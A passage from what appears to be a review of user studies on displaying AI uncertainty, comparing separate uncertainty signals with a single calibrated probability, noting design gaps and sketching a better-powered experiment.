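| Experiment | Comparison | People | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues, first | "Data" label or "knowledge" label | 80 | Not measured |
| Asrzad and colleagues | Either kind of uncertainty or none | 240 | Not reported |
| Holstein and colleagues, second | Range alone or range with two ratings | 80 | Not measured |
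| Behzad and colleagues | Confidence score or accuracy on similar cases | 272 | About the same |
| *Why not both?* | Probability alone or with recall and explanations | 112 | No further gain |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Bands alone or with past forecasts | 16 | No clear difference |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score, scores for steps or marked words | 192 | No significant difference |

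None of these experiments compared several separate signals with one calibrated probability that combines them as well as possible. Holstein and colleagues' second experiment comes closest, because the range already reflected both kinds of uncertainty, but it measured only reliance. In *Why not both?*, the group with more signals received information that the probability did not contain, so the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of the extra information from the effect of showing it separately.

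The experiments also gave people few ways to act on the cause of the uncertainty, though separate signals should help most when people can do so. Most participants could only accept the AI's answer or give their own. Those in the medical experiment could also search the web, but the scores did not indicate when a search was likely to help.

A direct test would show one group the combined probability, another the separate signals and a third both. Participants would choose between accepting the answer, asking for clarification, searching and paying for an expert, and the researchers would compare the total cost of each group's decisions. The groups would need to be large. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a two-point difference between two displays takes about 320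 people per group, and the experiment had about 55 per group.
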